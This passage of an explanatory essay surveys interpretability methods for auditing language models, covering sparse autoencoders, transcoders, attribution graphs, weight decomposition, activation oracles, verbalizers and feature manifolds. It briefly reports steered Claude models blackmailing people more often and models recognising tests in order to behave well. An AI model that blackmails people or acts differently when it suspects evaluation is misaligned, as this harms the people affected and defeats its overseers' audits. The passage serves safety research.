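Here eᵢ is a list of weights for latent i, and bᵢ is an offset. Any negative result becomes zero, so a latent can be completely off. The decoder assigns each latent a direction dᵢ, usually of length 1, and adds the directions together in proportion to the latents' activity:

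ĥ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + c

The constant c is the same for every token. Training adjusts all the weights, directions and offsets to make this quantity small, on average, over the recorded activations:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

The first term measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds the activation. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favors explanations with few active latents, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, an autoencoder with more latents than the activation has entries could rebuild everything perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. (Some newer versions drop the penalty and allow only a fixed number of latents to be active.)

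Suppose activations have two entries, and the autoencoder has learned one latent for praise, with direction (1, 0), and one for apology, with direction (0.6, 0.8). A reply that contains praise at strength 2 and apology at strength 1 has the activation 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8). Because the directions overlap, taking the dot product of this activation with each direction gives 2.6 and 2.2 rather than 2 and 1. The encoder therefore needs weights that differ from these directions. With weights (1, −0.75) for praise and (0, 1.25) for apology, and no offsets, it returns exactly 2 and 1.

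The loss explains why training would favor this answer. With λ = 0.1, three candidate explanations of (2.6, 0.8) compare as follows.

| Active latents | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise at 2, apology at 1 | (2.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Praise at 2.6 | (2.6, 0) | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Apology at 2.2 | (1.32, 1.76) | 2.56 | 0.22 | 2.78 |

Using a single latent reduces the penalty slightly but increases the error much more. Because of the penalty, the loss is lowest at about 1.97 and 0.97, slightly below the true strengths.

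Autoencoder training doesn't use labels for concepts such as praise or apology, so researchers have to label the latents from the passages that activate them most strongly. They can test a label by using it to predict whether the latent will be active on new passages. In another test, a judge tries to pick out the one passage that doesn't activate the latent from several that do.

These tests only establish what turns a latent on. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a question about the capital of Texas, the active latents included one that responds to law and government in Texas. A label saying so would be accurate, but the part about law hardly mattered in that answer.

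Researchers have to change a latent to find out what it does. Ablating the apology latent means subtracting its contribution, which turns (2.6, 0.8) into (2, 0). Researchers can also use the latent's direction as a steering vector. Either way, they check whether the reply apologizes less or more. Some well-labeled latents fail this test. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for May reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behavior. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether latents generally match what a model uses.

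### From a list of features to a mechanism

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point but not how the model computed it. A transcoder is a similar network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input, so its latents represent part of the computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.

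Once the transcoder replaces the MLPs, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the candidate outputs and the transcoder's errors. Each arrow shows how much one node contributes to another, which is the first node's activity times the strength of the connection. If a "Texas" latent is active at 2 and its connection to a "say Austin" latent is 0.5, it contributes 1. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers discard those that matter least. Their default settings remove about nine-tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behavior.

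Lindsey and colleagues used a graph of this kind to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the state's capital, or it might have memorized an association between Dallas and Austin. The graph contained both routes. To test the first route, the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The researchers could not have learned from the answer "Austin" alone that the model was using both routes.

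The method has large gaps. In an 18-layer test model, the version using the largest transcoder predicted the same next token as the original model on only half of a set of prompts. The graphs for individual prompts add corrections so that the outputs match exactly, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that the corrected version may still use different mechanisms from the original. The graphs also take as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, so they show what information moved but not why. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

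A crosscoder uses one set of learned features to reconstruct several sets of activations at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed it for following a feature across layers and for comparing two models. The second use is attractive for safety because a developer could train a crosscoder on the versions of a model from before and after a round of training, then look for features that only the later version uses, without guessing what the training changed. But Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that features exclusive to one model tend to activate often and respond to unrelated things, so the features the developer most wants to understand are among the hardest to interpret.

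### Taking apart the weights

All these methods start from activations. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has been developing a way to decompose the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) presented a version that needs less compute and is less sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) was the first to apply the approach to a full language model, which has four layers and 67 million parameters.

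The method writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has a direction v that it reads and a direction u that it writes. Given an activation h, the piece computes v · h and adds that multiple of u to the output. A second network estimates how much each piece matters at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the pieces to add up to the original weights while keeping the number that matter at each token as small as possible. On average, about 205 pieces mattered at each token.

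The crucial requirement is that removing the unimportant pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, must not change the model's output. During training, an adversary searches for the combination that changes the output most. The researchers explain the need for this with a thought experiment. For every text in the training data, someone could invent a separate set of weights that reproduces the model's output on that text and is active only there. Together, these weights would match the model perfectly on all the training data, but they would be a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the model, and they would reveal nothing about how it works. The argument about behaviorally identical models therefore also applies to explanations from interpretability methods that merely reproduce a model's outputs.

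The adversary also showed that one explanation was too simple. When the researchers switched off all the other pieces at once, 14 pieces were enough to predict the closing bracket in "< u , v >". When the adversary could switch some of the others partly back on, those 14 failed completely. For a closely related prediction, an explanation that took the adversary into account needed 162 pieces.

As a practical test, the researchers changed one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers say they chose the task because it looked easy. The decomposition as a whole also has limited resistance to attack, since the model's outputs stay fairly close to the original after 20 steps of adversarial search but not after 160. The result is promising, but the model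 is very small, and the method doesn't yet give an auditor a way to inspect a commercial assistant.

Decomposing weights could miss the flaw in the assistant that gives in after forty messages, even though its weights contain the flaw when its activations don't. The method learns which pieces matter by running the model on text, and researchers interpret a piece by looking at when it is active. If the training text contained no long conversations, the weights that cause the flaw could end up in a piece that never seems to matter, or in the small remainder that the pieces leave unexplained.

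### Is the search really undirected?

Even when researchers aren't looking for anything specific, choices such as which text they use affect what they can find. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats had them.

The strength of the sparsity penalty also affects the explanation. In the example with praise and apology, raising λ from 0.1 to 4 makes the loss lowest when the apology latent is off, so the apology disappears from the explanation. The number of latents matters too. If we allow a third latent, it can point at (2.6, 0.8) and reconstruct that activation by itself, at strength 2.72. With λ = 0.1, its penalty is 0.27, less than the 0.30 for praise and apology together. If replies often combine the two in this proportion, training may therefore produce a latent for apologetic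 praise and hide that the model represents praise and apology separately.

Then someone has to interpret the result. In Goodfire's model, the automatic labels missed that two pieces tend to respond to tokens just after the start of a text, whatever those tokens mean. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, try to avoid a separate labeling step. They train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description, rewarding both for accurate reconstruction. But they still choose the layer. They also begin by training both models on summaries written by Claude, and the style of those summaries persists in the descriptions. The descriptions include false details too, such as a king the text never mentioned.

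Researchers who start from internals still need a named target when there are too many latents to inspect. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, and reading each label for one minute would take 57 years without a break. In practice, researchers search the labels for words such as "deception" or ask a language model to select the worrying ones. Both methods rely on an idea of what a worrying latent looks like. Sharkey and colleagues discuss instead flagging cases where a model produces an output by an unusual mechanism, even if nobody can describe it. That would avoid the labels, but it requires confidence that the decomposition has identified the real mechanisms.

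Defenders of internals-first work can reply that these choices restrict the search much less than a named hypothesis does. A dictionary of a million latents, trained on chats at one layer, might turn up any of a vast number of things that the researcher never named. Researchers can also vary the text, layer or penalty and see whether anything new appears, even if they don't know what they are missing. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that better methods may remove some of the choices. Its decomposition used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even when the number available varied eightfold, whereas transcoders used almost every latent they were given.

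I find this reply convincing about a single probe, but behavior-first researchers don't have to stop at one.

 

A language model can propose thousands of hypotheses, and automated tests can check them. Lindsey and colleagues, in their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, expect such help to keep top-down methods useful. An undirected search therefore has the largest advantage for flaws that neither people nor language models would think to test for.

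### Can anyone understand enough?

The pragmatic case relied on the claim that researchers fool themselves without feedback from practical tasks. Gao answers that ambitious work has good feedback of its own. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones predicted from their explanations, or remove everything outside a proposed circuit, and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures devised so far, which leaves plenty of room to see progress.

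He points to some progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behavior with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. His team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but only in models it trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. The team hopes to extend the technique to existing models but has not yet done so.

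One commenter on Gao's essay doubted that full understanding is possible because a model contains too much detail, which is much the same reason Hendrycks and Hiscott give. Even to answer a single question with certainty, a researcher would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. That is hard in practice, partly because some components compensate when others are removed. The commenter also asked why the work shouldn't be called pragmatic if researchers settle for answers that are more reliable but not certain.

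Another commenter replied that deeper understanding could still be worth more than a simple signal. If developers use a probe to decide which training methods to keep, they create pressure toward models that the probe can't read. Researchers who know how the model works have a better chance of noticing this and correcting the underlying fault. This is a reason to pursue the work, but not yet to rely on it. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem this way should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

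## The case for using each for a different job

In 2025, large comparisons found that sparse autoencoders performed worse than simple methods, while other researchers kept using them to find interesting things. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) that both sets of results were right because the researchers were doing different jobs. They think autoencoders work poorly for acting on a known concept but well for discovering concepts nobody has named. On this view, a developer who wants to detect flattery should train a probe, while one who wants to know what is odd about a new assistant should look through an autoencoder's latents. The right order of work would then depend on what the researcher knows at the start.

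### Discovering a concept or acting on one

Peng and colleagues sort the results by whether the concept goes into the task or comes out of it.

| Task | The concept is | Result with autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a text contains a given concept | An input | No better than a simple classifier on the raw activations |
| Make a model's replies express a given concept | An input | Worse than prompting or fine-tuning |
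| Remove a model's knowledge of a given subject | An input | Poor |
| Find what makes news headlines attract readers | An output | More statistically significant hypotheses than other methods |
| Find what a model represents while rhyming or adding | An output | Mechanisms that researchers would have struggled to predict |

They suggest that detection results were poor because an autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly. Its latents therefore contain less information than the activations themselves, which puts a classifier that uses only the latents at a disadvantage.

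Researchers can use a less reliable tool for discovery because they can check what they find. Suppose a latent for flattery is active on 60% of flattering replies and 2% of all others. It would be a poor detector because it misses 40% of flattering replies, but it could still help a developer compare a new assistant, which flatters in 30% of its replies, with an old one that flatters in 10%. The latent would be active on 19.4% of the new assistant's replies and 7.8% of the old one's. That gap is wide enough to put flattery on a list of possible differences, and the developer can then score the replies directly to find the true rates.

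This check removes false leads but can't recover missed ones, which are usually worse for safety. If the autoencoder had no latent for flattery, the developer would have nothing to check and no sign that anything was missing.

The last two rows share the rhyming study's limit, since researchers had picked the behavior and only its explanation was unknown. Peng and colleagues therefore make a good case for using autoencoders to explain a chosen behavior, but an auditor needs a search less tied to a behavior picked in advance.

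### Using one model to read another's text

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, come closer to an open search. They run each document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of an autoencoder's 65,536 latents activate anywhere in the text, which gives them a long checklist of concepts for each document. To compare two collections, they calculate how often each latent appears in each one and look at the largest differences. A language model summarizes these differences as hypotheses, and another checks each hypothesis against the documents.

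They used this method to compare Grok-4's replies to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other leading models. Grok-4 clarified ambiguous questions about 20 percentage points more often than the others. For instance, when asked how many eggs had left a basket, it pointed out that the riddle had mentioned only a carton. The method found larger differences than asking a language model to compare the replies, and used between an eighth and a half as many tokens.

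They also searched for strange links in the data used to train Tulu-3, a model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. Here they looked for a property of prompts and a property of responses that occurred together unusually often, even though their labels had little in common. Their measure was normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) and p(y) are the shares of examples with each property, and p(x, y) is the share with both. The result is 0 if the properties are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Suppose that in 10,000 examples, 400 prompts have the first property and 300 responses have the second. If the properties were independent, about 12 examples would have both. If 270 examples have both, the NPMI is 0.86.

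In a sample of 10,000 training examples, latents for mathematics, lists and mathematical typesetting in the prompts co-occurred with latents for "hope" in the responses. The researchers read the examples and found math solutions containing the sentence "I hope it is correct". A language model searching the same data had missed the link. The researchers then wrote new prompts to see what triggered the sentence. Tulu-3 had learned to write it when a problem had several parts and featured a character, and sometimes wrote it in answers to coding questions too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never wrote it.

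The sentence came from a harmless formatting instruction that the people who built the dataset had given to the model that generated it, and they had documented this. Someone who read the documentation could have predicted the sentence, though probably not its spread to coding. The behavior isn't relevant to safety, but an open search did lead to a hypothesis that a behavioral test confirmed.

However, the activations in these studies came from the reader model, so the work on Grok-4 and Tulu-3 was a black-box study of their outputs and training data. It supports searching without a named target, but it doesn't show that a model's internals contain anything its outputs would not reveal. The same is true of the study of headlines, so rhyming and addition are the only successes in the table that came from the internals of the model under study.

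The reader's autoencoder also limits what the search can find, because only 61,521 of its latents came with labels. Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, which supplied the autoencoder, had removed many features related to harm, which are the ones a safety auditor would most want. The language model that missed the link in Tulu-3's data was probably Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Jiang and colleagues mainly used because it was cheap. A stronger model might have found the link.

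### Exploring first and testing at the end

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic divides the work by stage, exploring first and testing its ideas at the end. According to Google DeepMind, the group explores with whatever seems useful, including features, probes, steering vectors and prefilled replies.

The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use rather than in a test. The steered model blackmailed people more often. This was good evidence because the researchers had not set out to increase blackmail. If they had tried steering vectors until one produced it, they would have shown only that some vector can make the model misbehave. It is hard to keep these two approaches separate during free exploration, though. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing blackmail,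 and a researcher who has seen those results can hardly ignore them when choosing the next vector.

A project supervised by DeepMind's team also used an autoencoder to form a hypothesis and the model's behavior to test it. Researchers studying why models make up facts found autoencoder latents that seemed to be active only for people and things the model had learned about. By steering with those latents, they could make the model invent an answer instead of saying "I don't know", or say "I don't know" to an easy question.

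### Asking a language model what an activation means

Experts still have to interpret the results of autoencoders and attribution graphs, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. Two newer tools use a language model to put activations into words. An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about the activations, while an activation verbalizer describes them without being asked a specific question.

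Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a prompt that contains a question, the number of the layer the activations came from, and a placeholder for each activation. At an early layer, they add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

The scaling makes the added part as long as h, so that large and small activations arrive at the same strength.

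They then train the oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answers questions about instructions that the original model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In the second, it answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. This last task needs no labels, so any text can supply examples.

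An oracle may answer correctly for an uninteresting reason. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that, in which case the researcher might as well have read the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on invented biographies of 100 people. They gave the oracle activations from a sentence that contained only a person's name, then asked about such things as the person's favorite food. For the three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it. For Claude Haiku 3.5 it reached 35%. The oracles were therefore reading something that wasn't in the text. But the open models themselves gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so an oracle is worth the trouble mainly when a model won't or can't answer. (Oracles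 have also done well in audits of models trained to keep secrets.)

A verbalizer receives one activation and a fixed instruction to describe it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reward theirs according to how well a second model, the reconstructor, rebuilds the activation from the description. The reward is essentially

reward = −|h − ĥ|²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success on a scale where 0 means doing no better than guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

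A verbalizer can mention a concept that no researcher has named, because it can use any words and is rewarded for whatever helps reconstruction. For example, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, descriptions of its activations suggested that it had taken the user for a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give such unprompted descriptions more weight than an oracle's answers. If a researcher asks an oracle whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the question itself suggests a plausible answer. Rewording a question changed their own oracles' scores by as much as 10%.

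Oracles and verbalizers each share features with both camps. An oracle needs a question, as in behavior-first work, but it doesn't have to be trained on labeled examples of the concept. A verbalizer needs no question, but researchers often use it on a passage where the model has already done something strange. Both tools read internals, yet each is a large network that nobody fully understands. Researchers can calculate exactly why an autoencoder latent is active, but they can't tell which part of an activation led a verbalizer to choose a particular word. *SAEVerbalizer* combines autoencoders and verbalizers by training a language model to describe latents from their directions. Its main score measures agreement with existing labels, but those labels are guesses based on example passages, so the score can't establish that a description is correct.

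### Why the descriptions contain false details

Oracles tend to guess because their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. Verbalizers have a different problem. As a toy example, suppose a model is reading about Korean court records that name no king, and its activation is (0.6, 0.8).

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Korean court records | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.02 |
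| Korean court records that mention King Jungjong | (0.65, 0.75) | 0.005 |
| A recipe for soup | (1, 0) | 0.80 |

The second description is false, but it earns the highest reward because the king's name helps the reconstructor find the right region of the space. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing true claims usually hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which claims in a single description were false. They recommend trusting broad themes more than specific details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens more than those that appear once.

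Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this claim on one publicly released verbalizer, using its own reconstructor to compare descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the verbalizer's description of an activation above descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original description above a copy with one false claim added in only 60% of 35 comparisons, which could easily be chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

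Better training helps up to a point. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that penalizing false claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. Penalizing them only in a short final phase made the claims more accurate with little loss elsewhere. As training went on, the descriptions also became less informative about how a model had solved a math problem, even while reconstruction kept improving.

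In another of their experiments, they asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge a writer's age group or native language, or the period in which a book was written. It was nearly always more accurate when it read a verbalizer's descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the verbalizer had brought out information that the model couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did better still from the text alone. An auditor with access to a stronger model may not need the activations for questions like these, although that won't help when the model being audited is the strongest available.

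### Is "discover, then verify" a third position?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend a division of labor similar to Peng's, using verbalizers to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. This position largely combines the two earlier ones, looking for new ideas where the internals-first camp does and testing them as the pragmatists do. It adds the rule that money should go to internals when nobody can name the target. The case for that rule depends on evidence that internals supply better hypotheses than a capable language model reading the same transcripts. Jiang and colleagues made such a comparison, but with a cheap language model and another model's activations. On one narrower task, the evidence is against internals. Bazzani and Mossing report that, in a later study led by Adam Karvonen, several activation-based tools, including verbalizers, were no better than the transcript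 alone for predicting whether a prompt edit would change a model's behavior.

Using each method for a different job also requires a rule for conflicting evidence. The easier conflict is when a model visibly does something and the tool finds no sign of it. In a test where Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail someone, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but descriptions of activations from tokens right beside those remarks didn't mention the suspicion. In such cases, researchers should trust the behavior over the tool, because the tool plainly missed something.

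Researchers face a harder decision when a tool suggests a problem and a behavioral test finds none. Whether they should drop the hypothesis depends on how likely the test was to expose the problem, although "verify" seems to imply that they should. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is disposed to deceive its users, and that the test never flags an honest model. If the test would detect a deceptive model 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. If the test would detect it only 20% of the time, because the model can usually recognize the test and behave well, a clean result lowers the probability only to 44%.

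In the second case, the researcher needs a check that doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally during a test. The researcher can steer the model, provided they rule out side effects, or look for a cause in the training data, as Anthropic's researchers did with the Russian replies. They suspected that someone had translated prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data.

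## Whether features are directions, curves or surfaces

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders usually treat a concept as a single direction in activation space. This suits a concept that varies in degree, as flattery may, but it works less well for the days of the week, because a straight line from Monday to Sunday puts those neighboring days at opposite ends.

A feature manifold is a curve or curved surface along which a continuous concept varies. If models use many of them, both approaches have a problem. Someone who starts from internals may find a curve split into dozens of latents that are hard to interpret individually. Someone who starts from a named concept may steer the model's activations into a region they never normally reach.

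### Days and months on a circle

The best-known early evidence comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They took sparse autoencoders for GPT-2, a small older model, and sorted the latents into 1,000 clusters by how similar their directions were. They then rebuilt the model's activations from one cluster at a time and looked at the shapes. Three of the clusters showed a circle, one with the days of the week in order, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. Days and months also formed circles in the larger Mistral 7B.

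Any two unrelated features together take up two dimensions, just as a circle does. Engels and colleagues therefore required that a multi-dimensional feature be irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. A circle is irreducible because each coordinate restricts the other. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has a first coordinate of 0.6, its second must be 0.8 or −0.8. When the researchers scored all the clusters for irreducibility, days ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. They had already picked out these three clusters by eye, and they couldn't explain why they had found so few other interpretable shapes.

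They also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. The researchers then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of it to its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 of the 49 day questions and 10 of the 144 month questions right, so finding a circle in a model doesn't prove that the model can calculate with it.

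### Counting the characters in a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that track the number of characters so far. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap, and they are wider at higher counts. When they averaged the activations at each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. One number locates a point on this curve, but the curve bends through about six dimensions, which contain 95% of its variation.

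Bending the line into a curve lets the model keep neighboring counts apart while all the activations stay about the same size. To keep 150 counts distinguishable along a straight line, it would need either very large activations or very fine spacing. The model can also rotate a curve, which it can't do with a single line of numbers. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count until it nearly lines up with a similar curve for line width. The slight offset makes these heads respond most strongly when the line of text is almost full.

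To check that the model uses the curve, the researchers replaced the part of the activation in those six dimensions with the average for a different count. This changed whether the model broke the line. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

A linear probe also predicts the character count well, accounting for 98.5% of its variation after the model's second layer. But the model doesn't store the count along the probe's direction, so a researcher who stopped at that score would have missed how the model represents the count.

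Gurnee and colleagues had begun with probes and interventions alone, partly to test whether they needed the latents, and made no progress. They hadn't thought to distinguish the current count from the line width, and hadn't expected the width to appear only at line breaks. They doubt they could have reached a clear account without unsupervised latents. This is good evidence for decomposing activations, although, as in the rhyming study, the researchers had already chosen which behavior to study. The latents still needed interpretation, since dozens of them seemed vaguely related to line breaks until the team tested them on text with known counts. In a follow-up on open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports that automatic labels often missed what such latents do in counting.

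A simple geometric description can also miss much of a feature's structure. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealized helix to a language model's representation of character counts. The helix explained only 18% of the variation over counts from 20 to 300. Removing it had little effect on line breaking when lines were narrow, but the effect grew with line width.

### Ages, temperatures and colors

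In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such shapes more broadly in Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as "They are 40 years old" with 99 different ages, or a statement of the outdoor temperature with 150 different values. They recorded the activation at the last token in layer 19 and plotted the activations along the directions in which they varied most. Ages and temperatures each lay in order along an open path, and years formed a helix. About 900 colors formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along the other dimension.

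The researchers then steered along these shapes. For temperature, they divided the range into bins, took a sentence from the middle of the range, and moved its activation in small steps from the average of one bin to the average of the next. As the activation moved, the model's probabilities for words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning" changed smoothly and predictably.

To reason about what an autoencoder should do with such shapes, Bhalla and colleagues treat an activation as an additive mixture of manifolds:

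x = f₁(m₁) + f₂(m₂) + …

Each m is a position on one manifold, such as Monday on the circle of days, and each f places that manifold in activation space. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one activation. The activation for a sentence about a hot Monday might be the sum of a point on the day circle and a point on the temperature curve. If every manifold is a straight ray from zero, the model becomes the linear representation hypothesis. The researchers chose the model because they could prove things about it, and they don't claim that it describes real networks exactly.

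### How many latents a circle needs

Suppose an autoencoder must rebuild points on a circle of radius 1 using only one latent per point. If N latents point in evenly spaced directions, a point can be up to π/N radians from the nearest one. With the best possible strength for that latent, the largest error is sin(π/N).

| Latents available | Active at once | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 |
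| 8 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.098 |
| 3 | up to 2 | 0 |

Reconstructing the circle with an error under 0.1 takes 32 latents if only one can be active at a time. If two can be active together, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct it exactly. For example, the point halfway between the first two is their sum. Two latents are not enough because latents can't take negative values.

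The three-latent answer is simpler, but the sparsity penalty in an autoencoder's loss can favor the other one. Averaged around the circle, the strengths of the three latents add up to about 1.65, while a single latent out of 32 has a strength of about 1. If the penalty is 0.1 times the total strength, the three latents cost about 0.165 per point. The 32 cost about 0.103, including their small errors. (This assumes an encoder that always picks the best latent.)

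Bhalla and colleagues say that an autoencoder captures a manifold when one small, fixed group of latents can rebuild every point on it to within a chosen error. They call the alternative tiling, in which different latents cover different stretches of the manifold, and they distinguish two kinds. In shattering, the latents hardly overlap, so there might be one for Monday and another for Tuesday. In dilution, many latents overlap redundantly, and no small group can rebuild the whole manifold.

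Their subspace recovery theorem gives conditions for capturing a manifold. Suppose the manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions, the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly that space, and the absolute cosine between any two different directions in the dictionary is below 1/(2k − 1). If the autoencoder also reconstructs the manifold with a small error, then an idealized decoder using the same dictionary captures the manifold with an error of about the same size. The cosine limit is 1/3 for a flat circle and 1/11 for a curve that occupies six dimensions, like the one for character counts.

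The theorem assumes that the dictionary already contains the right latents and doesn't show that training will put them there. Its idealized decoder chooses latents by a search procedure that allows negative strengths, whereas a real autoencoder uses a trained encoder that doesn't allow them. The three latents in the table violate the limit because their cosines are −0.5, and the 32 latents violate it because neighboring directions have a cosine of 0.98. The theorem therefore shows what a well-arranged dictionary would make possible, and researchers need experiments to find out what real dictionaries do.

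### What trained autoencoders do

Bhalla and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose structure they knew. They made six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, and placed all 48 shapes at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from a few of these shapes, plus a little noise. They rescaled the shapes so that large ones wouldn't dominate training. They then trained autoencoders with 512 latents on two million of these activations, varying the number of latents that could be active at once from 3 to 25.

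The score measured how well a few latents, about as many as a shape has dimensions, could reconstruct that shape's contribution. The autoencoder captured shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, it split the shapes across unrelated groups of latents, and with many more, it diluted them. Researchers usually choose this number to balance sparsity against accuracy, but it also affects whether a small group of latents captures a whole shape.

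They trained five types of autoencoder on Llama's activations over 500 million tokens of text and examined those that explained roughly 85% or more of the variation. None of the types captured the manifolds compactly. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions a shape occupied, which is the pattern of dilution. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. Someone reading the labels of these latents one by one might not realize that the latents together form a single timeline.

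### Putting the pieces back together

If autoencoders break up manifolds, researchers need a way to find the pieces that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents that point in similar directions. This can fail under capture, because the latents that span a space may be at right angles to each other. Grouping latents that are often active together could instead combine pieces of different manifolds. For example, latents for temperature and for days might both be active in weather reports.

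Bhalla and colleagues use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They record only whether each latent is on (s = 1) or off (s = −1), and fit this formula for the probability of a whole pattern:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how latents i and j are related after controlling for all the others. If a "weather report" latent fully explains why temperature and day latents occur together, the coupling between the temperature and day latents should be close to zero. Latents that jointly capture a manifold are active together, so their couplings are positive, while those that shatter a manifold have negative couplings because when one is active, the others are not. The couplings are strong in both cases, so an algorithm can search for tightly connected groups of latents without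 knowing what they represent.

In a small comparison using three latents for each of three manifolds, the Ising couplings and a simpler measure of shared activity separated the latents by manifold most clearly, while similarity of direction did not separate them. Dilution remains difficult because it mixes positive and negative couplings. Bhalla and colleagues describe their method as a workaround until someone designs autoencoders that handle manifolds directly.

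These results bear on the order of work, because researchers found different manifolds in different ways.

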